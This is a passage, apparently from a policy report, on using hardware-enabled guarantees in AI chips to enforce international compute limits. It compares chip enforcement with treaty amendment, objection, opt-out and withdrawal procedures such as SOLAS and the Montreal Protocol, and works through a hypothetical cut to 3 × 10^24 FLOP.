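In all these arrangements, chips enforce the rules. Under a verification-based agreement, chips would only prove what they had computed, and states would respond to violations by other means, probably including leaving the agreement themselves. This would avoid most of the problems with signatures, because nobody would have the power to change what other people's chips could do.

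Enforcement has two advantages over verification. First, a government couldn't quickly abandon the rules, because it couldn't rewrite them alone, and building new chips without guarantee processors would take time and give others a chance to react. If a verification-based agreement collapsed, every participant would already have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately start doing what the agreement had forbidden. Second, chips that enforced their own rules would need less monitoring.

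But enforcement could fail for one side only. Suppose a state secretly found a software flaw that let it remove the rules from a very large number of its own chips. If the state was also an approver, it could block any new update while its rivals remained bound by the old ruleset. Extending that ruleset would keep the rivals' chips running, but under the same limits. If the rivals refused to extend it, or the state had enough votes to block an extension, their chips would lock down while the state's kept running.

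Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of such an outcome could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to key states. Under k-of-n signing, the remaining states could repair the flaw or lift the limits on their own chips, provided the state that escaped didn't have enough votes to block them. Requiring unanimity protects each state from abusive rules, but it also lets a cheating state block the repair.

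Overall, Aarne and Petrie judge verification likely to be more stable, as long as it can address the risks that motivated the agreement. If one side were caught breaking the rules, the other could respond at once, without having to break into its own chips first. The exception would be if breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage, which they didn't consider plausible in 2025.

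Chips could block only the most dangerous kinds of training outright, while developers shared verified test results for other powerful models. If a government claimed to have lost some chips, other states could deny the operating licences those chips need to run.

### When staying in pays

Aarne and Petrie support their comparison with a simple model of two rival states. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let r be the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the state that defects first would win if no catastrophe happened. Neither state gains by defecting first if:

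U × (1 − r) × p < 1

Their example uses U = 1.5 and r = 0.1. A state would then defect only if 1.35 × p were at least 1, which means it would have to put its chance of winning, p, at about 0.74 or higher. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, that threshold would fall to about 0.56.

The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. States that valued extra territory and resources in direct proportion would put it at 2 to 10, while states content with their present position would put it near 1. For the risk, Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without coordination, and that states less worried than this wouldn't negotiate an agreement.

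In the model, defection is worth much more if a cheat can free its own chips while the rules still bind its rival's. If chips only verify compliance, a cheat might gain little before others responded, so p would stay near 0.5 and, with the example values, defection would be worth 0.68. If a cheat could escape the rules alone, p might rise to 0.9 and defection would be worth 1.22, more than staying in. The risk of catastrophe would then have to exceed 26 per cent for staying in to be the better choice again.

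Even a state certain to win the race does better by not defecting if the risk, r, is above 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this cut-off as 1/U, which agrees with their own inequality only when U is 2. By their cut-off, the agreement would be stable with U at 4 and a 30 per cent risk, although a certain winner would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from defecting. The error doesn't affect their main example.

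The model's assumptions matter more. It treats losing to a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold for p in their example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. The model also treats every violation as total defection and assumes the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects one. Real disputes could begin with a refused inspection or a few missing chips, and a state caught cheating might rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive checks.

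Joining is harder to explain than staying, because one state may already be ahead. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and would stay out of the agreement. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent instead of 10, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would join. The trailing state could also offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader.

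### What existed by late 2026

Some of the parts were already in use. Nvidia's H100 chip has keys fused into it at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware when it starts up, and can prove its configuration to others, according to a RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The flexHEG design uses the same kind of check, but on ordinary devices only the manufacturer signs the firmware. A flexHEG system would add several signers, a processor that can inspect the chip's work, and a tamper-resistant enclosure.

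*Technical Options* reports that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim its security features could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. It also mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. This can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but the prototype is far from enforcing a ruleset. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a much more sceptical view, that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative" and "unproven".

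US legislators were concentrating on where chips go, because of smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That article says the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, but a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, covered in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, says it requires location verification.

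*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the definition of a "chip security mechanism" from the text that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed. The options include a location check and periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on exported chips. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a buyer could hide evidence before a scheduled visit.

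The location check would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip could be. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could implement the measures, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

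In mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the final text in December, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain after the midterm elections. The act's mechanisms would help detect diverted chips but would not limit what a chip computes.

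Estimates of how long flexHEG itself would take to engineer are fairly short. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work.

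Replacing the chips already in data centres would take longer. *Technical Options* estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the features into all leading designs, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the new chips would finish displacing the old ones sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with limited guarantees or none, so a developer with enough of them could train above a limit that the new chips enforced.

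## What carries over to chip rules, and a worked procedure

The flexHEG design specifies which signatures a chip accepts, but governments would still need a way to decide when to sign. Treaty bodies have made comparable decisions for decades. The table compares six treaty procedures with the EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold, the only one of the seven that already covers AI.

| Procedure | What may change | Who adopts | Objection period | What blocks it | Individual opt-out | Time to force | Record |
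|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Existing limits and conversion factors | Consensus, or two thirds of votes with a majority in both country groups | None | Nothing after adoption | None | 8 to 10 months after adoption in the first five rounds | Seven rounds since 1990 |
| SOLAS | Technical annex, except chapter I | Two thirds of votes in committee | Normally 2 years, at least 1 | More than a third of parties, or half of world tonnage | By objecting | At least 18 months after adoption | Nearly 60 sets from 1981 to 2018, one recorded objection |
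| MARPOL | Annexes | Two thirds of votes in committee | At least 10 months | A third of parties, or half of world tonnage | By notice, but foreign ports still apply the rule | At least 16 months after adoption | Routine changes pass; the climate charge stalled before adoption |
| ICAO | Standards in the annexes | 24 of 36 Council members | About 4 months | 97 of 193 states | By filing a difference, except over the high seas | About 8 months after adoption | No standard blocked in over 70 years |
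| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical lists and technical annex rules | Executive Council, or the conference if a party objects | 90 days | One objection forces a vote; more than a third of votes then defeats it | None | Up to 360 days from proposal if nobody objects | Novichok listing took 600 days |
| Health regulations | Any provision | World Health Assembly | 10 months | Nothing after adoption | By rejection or reservation | 12 months after notice | Parties split between several versions |
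| EU AI Act | The 10^25 FLOP threshold | European Commission | 3 months, extendable to 6 | Parliament or the Council of the EU | None | 3 to 6 months after adoption, or less | Unused as of July 2026 |

Under all seven, governments and companies can learn the date of a change before it applies. The delay between adoption and entry into force can be very regular. A list kept by the Hong Kong Marine Department includes nine sets of amendments to SOLAS and its protocols that governments adopted between December 2010 and May 2014, and each entered into force 18 to 20 months after adoption. Montreal, SOLAS and MARPOL also require six months' notice of a proposal, which gives governments time to find out what a change would cost before anyone votes on it.

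Most of the procedures cover only a defined subject, and the narrower the subject, the harder it tends to be for a state to opt out. The EU threshold is a single number, and a Montreal adjustment can change only existing limits and factors. Neither has an opt-out. ICAO can set standards on almost anything to do with air navigation, and the World Health Assembly can amend any part of the health regulations, but a state can opt out of either without permission. SOLAS and MARPOL are in between, since a state can opt out but its ships may face consequences abroad.

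Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but it makes sense that governments give up the right to refuse updates when they can foresee what they might have to accept. A guarantee processor could in principle enforce almost any condition on computing, so a chip treaty without opt-outs would need a short list of what an update may change.

### How much the default matters

Tacit acceptance depends on governments not objecting when they could. How often states use an option like this depends heavily on how the treaty frames it, according to *Treaty Options* (Galbraith 2013), a study of clauses that let states vary their level of commitment.

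Many treaties let each state choose whether the International Court of Justice may settle disputes about the treaty. Some give the court jurisdiction only over states that opt in, while others give it jurisdiction over every party that doesn't opt out. Galbraith, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, compared what states did under the two wordings. Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* reports Galbraith's finding that 80 per cent of states stayed under the court's jurisdiction where a treaty had an opt-out clause, but only a small percentage accepted it where the treaty had an opt-in clause. The UN climate convention has an opt-in clause, and at the time only the Netherlands had used it.

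A second comparison covered human rights treaties, some of which put an optional commitment in a clause of the main treaty and others in a separate protocol that states can join. For the most part, states joined the protocols at much higher rates than they used the opt-in clauses. If governments simply weighed costs and benefits, where the commitment appeared would make little difference. Galbraith explains the gap by citing behavioural economics studies, which have found that people tend to favour the default option. She advises negotiators who want robust treaties to avoid opt-in clauses.

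At the 80 per cent rate, 48 of a treaty's 60 parties would let a new chip rule bind them and 12 would object, short of the 21 objections needed to block it under SOLAS. But the rate comes from observation, and negotiators may have chosen opt-out clauses for treaties whose parties already trusted the court. Hyvarinen reports that the pattern holds after allowing for other factors, but cautions that some of the findings may not apply directly to climate talks. Tomer Broude, writing in Opinio Juris (2015), praised the study for showing the effect quantitatively, though he works on similar behavioural explanations himself.

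A bigger doubt is that defaults may matter less when the stakes are higher. Accepting the court's jurisdiction has little effect on a government until another state sues it, whereas a lower compute limit would affect the largest developers on its first day. Opponents of the shipping charge did not accept it through inaction. A favourable default would probably keep many countries without large AI developers in a chip agreement, but it would do much less to keep the few governments with the most to lose, because they would read every proposal closely.

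### Silence cannot produce a signature

Silence can count as acceptance in a treaty because acceptance is only a legal status. Unless enough governments send objections to IMO's Secretary-General by a set date, an amendment counts as accepted. A guarantee processor, however, runs a new ruleset only if the file has enough valid signatures. Governments that do nothing produce no signatures, so someone has to hold a key and sign. Aarne and Petrie compare ways of counting signatures but do not cover acceptance by silence. The options below are inferences from the treaty rules and the chip design, and there are no published tests of them.

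The treaty could oblige every approver to sign within, say, two weeks once the objection period had ended without a block. But a government that had objected unsuccessfully could break the treaty by not signing, and the chips would go on enforcing the old limit during the dispute. Other governments might want to sign but be stopped by a court or legislature. If chips required every approver's signature, one missing signature would block an update, as 21 objections among 60 parties would under SOLAS. This would return the procedure to explicit acceptance, under which six sets of SOLAS amendments stalled.

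Alternatively, the parties could give a signing key to the depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's records. The depositary would sign an update after confirming that too few parties had objected to block it. This closely copies tacit acceptance, since a government that does nothing accepts the rule. But it also creates a single key that can rewrite the rules on every chip, which a thief or the depositary's host government might obtain. Splitting the key between offices in several countries would reduce that risk, as would limiting what it can sign. The flexHEG engineering volume already allows for fewer signatures when an update only changes a number within a preset range. If chips accepted the depositary's key for such updates alone, whoever took it could only change those numbers within their ranges.

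A time-locked update needs no new key holder. The governments that vote for a change sign it when they adopt it, with a start date after the objection period ends. Chip owners load the signed file, and the change takes effect on the start date unless the chip has received a set number of signed objections. As under SOLAS, the new rule takes effect if governments stay silent, because its supporters have already signed it.

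The weak point is that a chip can count only the objections that reach it, and its owner controls the connection. This hardly matters when an update lowers a limit, since an owner who dislikes the cut will pass on every objection. But when an update raises a limit, an owner who wants the change can withhold objections, and the looser rule will take effect even though enough governments objected to block it. Time locks are therefore suitable for lowering limits, but raising one should require a new signature after the objection period, from the approvers or the depositary. A chip treaty would probably need both procedures, since the Montreal Protocol's parties have both tightened and loosened limits by adjustment.

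A government with enough weight to block a cut to a limit alone could secretly sign an objection and send it only to its own data centres, so that the new limit would bind everyone else's chips but not its own. The old ruleset's expiry date protects against this if extensions take a majority of approvers, because the government couldn't then extend the old ruleset alone.

### Old treaty rules stay, old chip rules run out

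When the parties to a treaty can't agree on a new limit, the old one normally continues, so a government that prefers the old limit can keep it by refusing to agree. If a chip ruleset expires before governments agree on a new one, the chips either lock down or switch to the baseline ruleset. Both outcomes favour whichever government can best do without its chips.

A SOLAS amendment that goes through the committee takes at least 24 months from proposal to entry into force. If a chip ruleset expired after three months, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, it would have to be extended at least seven times before the new one was ready.

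Each extension would be a deadline, and deadlines influence governments. *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law* (Galbraith 2015) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case study. Talks began in the late 1960s, but there was little emphasis on finishing until President George H. W. Bush called in May 1991 for a target date. Negotiators sent the final text to the UN General Assembly in September 1992. Of the convention's 165 signatories, 154 signed in 1993. Four of the other eleven signed in April 1997, the last month in which they could.

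But deadlines can also make agreement harder. In laboratory experiments, people negotiated more closed-mindedly once they had a deadline. Galbraith thinks many such findings have at least modest relevance to international affairs, though she stresses that considerable uncertainty remains. She also describes how Secretary of State Madeleine Albright exaggerated what the United States would lose by missing the convention's entry-into-force date. If chips locked down on expiry, the loss from missing a deadline would be large enough that a government would not need to exaggerate it.

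Letting a majority extend the current ruleset would bring chips close to the treaty default, but would require a vote every quarter. The parties could avoid most of those votes by instructing the depositary to extend the current ruleset while a proposal was pending. A key that could only extend rules would be much less dangerous than one that could change them, although its holder could still secretly extend an old version after a new one had replaced it.

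A chip ruleset could also contain a schedule of cuts, as the 1987 Montreal text did. Under that text, CFC limits would halve in 1998 unless a large majority decided otherwise. The approvers would sign the chip schedule once, and the chip would lower the limit each year using its own clock. Normally the supporters of a cut have to gather votes, but under a schedule its opponents would have to.

### Which procedure suits which rule

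Most of the treaties put their more sensitive provisions under a slower procedure. The same approach would sort chip rules as follows.

| Chip rule | How it would change | Closest treaty case |
|---|---|---|
| Security patches | A technical body signs, the patch runs at once, and any party can force a review | Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| FLOP totals | A two-thirds vote within a preset range, binding on every party | Montreal adjustments |
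| Lists of permitted workloads | Tacit acceptance, with a vote if any party objects | The chemical weapons schedules |
| New powers, such as remote disabling | Explicit acceptance by each state | SOLAS articles and chapter I |

**Security patches.** Aarne and Petrie expect engineers to patch firmware even when no rule has changed, so that the chips keep to the spirit of what states agreed. Fixing a flaw that lets owners escape a limit can't wait 18 months. Patches could follow the chemical weapons model, in which any party can force a wider vote. But a patch should stay in place during the dispute, and should not lapse after 30 days as an emergency threshold would under MIRI's draft treaty, because removing it would restore the flaw. Someone could also pass off a rule change as a patch. The parties to the chemical weapons treaty can decide whether a change is technical. Reviewers of a chip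 patch would need the same power, as well as access to the source code.

**FLOP totals.** If states could be bound by different versions of a compute limit, as they can under the health regulations, those that refused a cut would gain a competitive advantage. The Montreal procedure avoids this because an adjustment binds all parties. Its parties added HFCs by amendment and made the limits adjustable afterwards, and a chip treaty could introduce its first compute limit the same way. Changes to the rules for counting operations should go through the same procedure as changes to the limit, because they can tighten or loosen it, as changes to the warming factors can for HFCs.

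The main argument against this placement comes from the Kyoto Protocol, under which no country's emissions target could change without that country's consent. As a compromise, the treaty could let the parties move the limit only within a preset range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A government would then know the worst outcome when it joined, and going outside the range would take an amendment. Governments that still wanted a chance to object might insist on an objection stage like the one in SOLAS.

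**Lists of permitted workloads.** The nearest equivalent is the chemical weapons schedules, which change one entry at a time. Most additions to a list of approved workloads would probably be uncontroversial, so silence could count as consent, and one objection would send a doubtful entry to a vote. Entries would also need careful wording. In the Novichok case, entry 15 covers a single compound and misses its close relatives, whereas a permitted-workload entry that was too broad would let owners run jobs that nobody had reviewed. Approvals should also expire, because otherwise one government could object and delay the removal of an approved model after researchers had discovered how to misuse it.

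**New powers.** SOLAS requires explicit acceptance for changes to its articles and its general rules on inspection, and the chemical weapons treaty excludes challenge inspections from its faster procedure. Remote disabling should be treated the same way, since it would let outsiders switch off a country's data centres. For a similar reason, Aarne and Petrie reject having one bloc design the guarantee processors for another bloc's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the designer restrict those chips in unexpected ways. The objection to using tacit acceptance for the shipping charge would be much stronger against a power to disable chips.

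### A hypothetical cut from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP

In this hypothetical example, a treaty with 60 parties lets chips take part in training runs above 10^25 FLOP only with a licence. Every AI chip in those countries contains a guarantee processor. The treaty copies the SOLAS amendment procedure, at the fastest pace SOLAS allows, and uses time-locked updates to lower the limit. One party proposes lowering it to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

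SOLAS's attendance rule doesn't transfer to chips. With 60 parties, 20 could attend a meeting and 14 of them could adopt an amendment. A chip can count signatures but can't count who was in the room, so it would have to accept any 14 signatures, and 14 governments could then write rules for everyone without meeting. A fixed number is safer. ICAO's Council, for instance, needs 24 votes out of 36 however many members attend. In the example, chips require signatures from 40 of the 60 parties for a new ruleset and 31 for an extension.

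| Date | Governments | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2035 | A party proposes the cut, and the secretariat circulates it | Version 7 enforces 10^25 FLOP and lasts three months at a time |
| 1 July 2035 | The committee adopts the cut by 42 votes to 8, and the 42 sign version 8 | Owners can load version 8, which stays inactive |
| 1 July 2036 | The objection period ends with 12 objections, from parties with 9 per cent of the world's compute | Version 8 keeps its start date, because the objections reach neither threshold |
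| 1 October 2036 | A majority extends version 7 for the last time | Version 7 will expire at the end of December |
| 1 January 2037 | The cut enters into force | Version 8 enforces 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and chips without it lock down |

Entry into force and installation fall on the same day only because the last extension of version 7 ends then. If the approvers had extended it on 1 December instead, some owners could have kept the old limit until the end of February. An extension needs 31 signatures, so the 18 parties that did not sign version 8 can't prolong version 7 without help from at least 13 governments that did.

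The procedure works as designed, but the resulting limit is weak. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the estimate that MIRI's researchers cite, they improve ninefold between the proposal and entry into force. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2037 could then produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2035. The new limit would therefore allow more capable models than the old one did on the day of the proposal. To keep the limit as strict as it was that day, the parties would have had to choose about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

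A Montreal adjustment that took about 15 months, as the 1997 methyl bromide cut did, would do better but still fall slightly behind, at the equivalent of 1.2 × 10^25. The parties could solve this by adopting a schedule of yearly cuts based on expected progress and correcting it with later votes.

### Who could block the cut alone

Under SOLAS's headcount threshold, an amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, so 21 of the 60 parties could cancel the cut. If all 27 EU members were among the 60, they could block it together. The EU has less than 5 per cent of frontier AI compute, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. China would need 20 other governments to object with it.

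The second SOLAS threshold is half of the world's gross tonnage. In shipping, only a group of governments can reach it, but one government could if installed compute replaced tonnage. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The United States could therefore cancel the cut even if the other 59 parties supported it. Those 59 couldn't reach the compute threshold without the United States, even if they all objected.

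| Way of counting | United States | China | China's share if the United States is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 36% |
| Where large clusters stood in May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 60% |
| Who owned the chips at the end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At least 17% |

The cluster figures come from Epoch AI, and the Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American ownership figure counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the true share is higher. The United States has a veto under every method. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the published cluster data for China as lower bounds, but if China had twice the compute in the first row, the American share would still be about 65 per cent, enough to keep the veto.

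The last column matters if the United States stays outside the treaty. SOLAS counts objectors' ships as a share of "the world's merchant fleet", but a parallel clause in another maritime convention, reproduced by i-law, counts them as a share of the parties' fleets alone. Under the SOLAS wording, no group could block a change through the compute threshold without the United States. Under the other wording, if every other country with AI chips joined, China alone would have a veto with compute counted by cluster location, but not with the other two methods.

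Each method has its own disputes. A ship has one flag, but a data centre can belong to a company from one country, stand in another and serve customers in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many clusters are available through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute is capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has required licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of access. If the treaty counted compute by user, one party's export rules could reduce another party's voting weight.

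Smuggling makes chips even harder to count. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, which could also be used to set voting weights. A state would gain voting weight by declaring its chips, which might encourage disclosure, but declaring smuggled chips would mean admitting how it got them.

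The weights would also need to be calculated as of a fixed date. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity at the end of a one-year objection period would not have existed at the start. The simplest solution is to record each party's share in the time-locked update when it is adopted.

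Raising the compute threshold to 80 per cent would remove the American veto on present figures, but the veto might soon return. The United States received 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. A chip treaty could instead copy the double majority that replaced the Montreal Protocol's consumption test, requiring one majority among the states with the most compute and another among the rest.

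The United States would have to agree to that before it joined. Article X of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS) allowed the convention to enter into force only once its parties had half of the world's merchant shipping. If the treaty set the same condition for compute, it could not enter into force without the United States, because all other countries together have only 28 per cent.

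## Which opt-out rights would survive on chips

In the hypothetical cut from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve governments objected. Under SOLAS, their objections would have exempted them. Version 8 still lowered the limit in their territory, because the signed file contained one limit for everybody. Using a treaty's voting procedure to update chips doesn't automatically carry over its opt-outs, so designers would have to build each one in.

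### A different rule needs a different file

To opt out of a treaty update, a state only has to send a letter and leave its national law unchanged, and its companies can keep following the old rule. On a chip, the old rule ends when its ruleset expires. A state that wants a rule other than the updated one then needs a file containing that rule, with enough valid signatures.

The chip also has to determine which state's rule applies to it. Aarne and Petrie describe two possible mechanisms, though they propose them for controlling where chips go. A chip could check that it is close enough to a trusted landmark server, which links it to a territory, or it could require an operating licence signed by the government of the country it was sold to.

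The table shows what six ways of escaping a treaty rule would require. These requirements are inferences from the flexHEG design and the treaty procedures.

| Way out | What the chip would have to do | Who signs | Could other parties see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting before the date | Apply the old limit within the new ruleset | The objecting state and the depositary | Yes, in the depositary's records |
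| Temporary exemption | Apply the old limit until a set date | The exempt state and the depositary | Yes, including the end date |
| Filing a difference | Nothing for a stricter rule; run a different ruleset for a looser one | Nobody for a stricter rule; the approvers for a looser one | Yes for a looser rule |
| Rejecting a change | Keep the old ruleset past its expiry, or fall back to the baseline | A majority at each extension; nobody for the baseline | Yes, if chips prove their version |
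| Withdrawing from the treaty | Accept rules signed by the leaving state alone | The approvers, in advance | Yes |
| Quietly not applying the rule | Nothing, since the owner has to get around the chip | Nobody | Only through inspections or intelligence |

**Objections** are fairly easy to reproduce on chips. The 42 governments that signed version 8 couldn't know who would object during the following year, but they could have included a general clause under which a chip assigned to a state keeps the old limit if it receives that state's signed objection. The supporters would thus have approved every exemption in advance. The chip should also require the depositary's signature, because otherwise a government could secretly exempt its own data centres.

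A **temporary exemption** could use the same clause with an end date. SOLAS relies on the government to apply the new rule when its extra year ends, whereas a chip would apply it automatically when its clock reached the end date. The exemption should be a setting inside version 8, because if the state stayed on version 7, its chips would miss later security fixes.

**Filing a difference** would change more. A government that wants a stricter rule, ICAO's category A, could impose it through national law without changing the chip's ruleset. A looser rule, category C, would need a separate ruleset signed by the approvers. Under ICAO, each state judges whether a standard is impracticable and only has to give notice of its difference. On chips, the approvers would make that judgement, so the state would need their permission. The records would be better, though, because a chip would run a looser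 rule only if somebody had signed it.

**Rejecting a change**, as states can under the health regulations, would be the hardest right to preserve. A state can stay under an old version of the regulations for as long as it likes. On chips, the old ruleset would need signatures from a majority every three months, mostly from governments that had voted to replace it. Engineers would also have to write and test security patches for each old version still in use.

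A state that rejected the lower limit could instead let its chips fall back to the baseline ruleset, but it would then face tighter restrictions than the states that had accepted the limit.

### What remains of quiet non-compliance

Governments can often escape a rule by not complying with it, though no treaty gives them that right. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, examined rules that bind states without their acceptance. A state that dislikes such a rule can try to renegotiate it, use an escape clause or leave the treaty, but Helfer argues that non-compliance is usually the most plausible response. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of former Soviet countries that couldn't meet their Montreal Protocol limits in the early 1990s. Leaving would have made them worse off, and the other parties refused to renegotiate, so non-compliance may have looked like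 the attractive choice.

Chips would prevent most of this for the rules they enforce, and the remaining options would be harder to arrange. A government could let companies tamper with chips, hide chips that have no guarantee processor, or report working chips as lost. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may also be able to make companies falsify their records.

Their proposed defences include random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras in data centres, and logs of when each chip was switched off. An owner would have to explain any gap in the log, because someone might have opened the device during that time. Failed chips would go to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder to report a working chip as broken.

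Secret signatures would be difficult to rule out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that anyone can prove an update was signed by showing the signature, but proving that no other update was signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. Other parties could therefore check the exemptions they had been told about without being sure there were no others.

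If chips only verified compliance, a state could still use any of these opt-out rights, but other governments would notice when chip owners stopped providing proof.

### Leaving on paper

All four of the older treaties let a state withdraw.

| Treaty | Clause | Earliest notice | Withdrawal takes effect | Reason required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Article 19 | Four years after the state took on the first CFC limit | One year after the depositary receives notice, or later if the state chooses | None |
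| SOLAS | Article XI | Five years after the convention entered into force for the state | One year after IMO receives notice, or later if the state chooses | None |
| Chicago Convention | Article 95 | Any time since April 1950 | One year after the United States, the depositary, receives notice | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Article XVI | Any time | 90 days after notice | Extraordinary events that have jeopardised the state's supreme interests |

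A government that acts quickly can often leave a treaty before a new rule applies to it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the methyl bromide cuts on 17 September 1997. A state that gave notice that day would have been out a year later, over three months before the first lower limit applied. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a new listing normally takes 180 days to enter into force, twice the 90 days' notice needed to withdraw. Aviation standards usually apply about eight months after adoption, which is too soon for a state to withdraw first, but it can file a difference.

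Withdrawal ends a government's legal obligation, and the government can then change its national law. It would not affect a guarantee processor, which cannot detect who belongs to a treaty. Suppose one of the objectors in the hypothetical example gave notice on 1 January 2037. It would be free of the treaty on 1 January 2038, but its chips would still enforce the 3 × 10^24 FLOP rule. When that ruleset expired, the government could install the next one, written without its vote, or let its chips lock down.

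A withdrawal could also prevent the remaining parties from changing the rules on their own chips. If every approver must sign an update and the departing state is an approver, the others can't remove its key without its signature. They could extend the current ruleset by majority but couldn't change it without the departed state's consent.

The parties could solve both problems by preparing signed files when they join. One file would remove a departing approver's key. Another would release the departing state's chips from the joint rules once the state had signed a notice of withdrawal, the depositary had confirmed the date, and a year had passed on the chip's clock. The state's own signature would then be enough to change the rules on its chips. To stop a depositary from blocking the exit, the chips could accept confirmation from any one of several offices. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar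 safeguard for operating licences, in which a licence from any one of a group of major states would keep a chip running.

Releasing a state's chips from the rules would remove part of the appeal of enforcement by chips, because the state could then abandon the rules on its own. It would have to give a year's notice, but at the end of the year a large stock of chips would become unrestricted at once. The treaty could instead release the chips in stages, perhaps a twelfth each month, to give other states more time to respond.

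### A state that makes its own chips

Without a release, the effect of leaving would depend heavily on whether a state had its own chip industry. A country that did could start making chips without guarantee processors once its withdrawal took effect. If its computing power grew at the worldwide rate Emberson estimates and every new chip was unrestricted, about 70 per cent of that computing power would be outside the rules after one year. The other parties would have had the notice period and that year to react.

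That estimate assumes favorable conditions for the departing state. According to Aarne and Petrie, no single country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so other governments could slow production by withholding machines or materials. They add that states might deliberately spread the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make chips alone. A treaty that did this would bind its strongest members more tightly, and they would have to agree to it.

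A country that imports its chips would have no comparable way out. It could buy only what the producing countries sold, which would presumably be chips with guarantee processors. It could still use older unrestricted chips, although Aarne and Petrie expect governments to register those and recall some for refitting. Every party would have the same formal right to leave, but only countries with a chip industry could make much use of it.

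### How little an exemption has to cover

The case for opt-outs is that they bring states into a treaty and keep them there. Nearly every country belongs to ICAO, where a state can refuse a standard by sending a letter. A government that fears future limits might also be more willing to sign a chip treaty if it could refuse individual limits.

The case against opt-outs is leakage, the movement of restricted activity to places where the restriction doesn't apply. A large training run would need relatively few chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips need two years for 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 320 chip-years, which 1,170 chips could complete in 100 days at full rated speed. Real training runs are slower, so 3,500 chips may be a safer estimate. Any exempt state with a cluster that size could host a run more than three times the limit that applied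 elsewhere, and a foreign developer could rent the chips over the internet.

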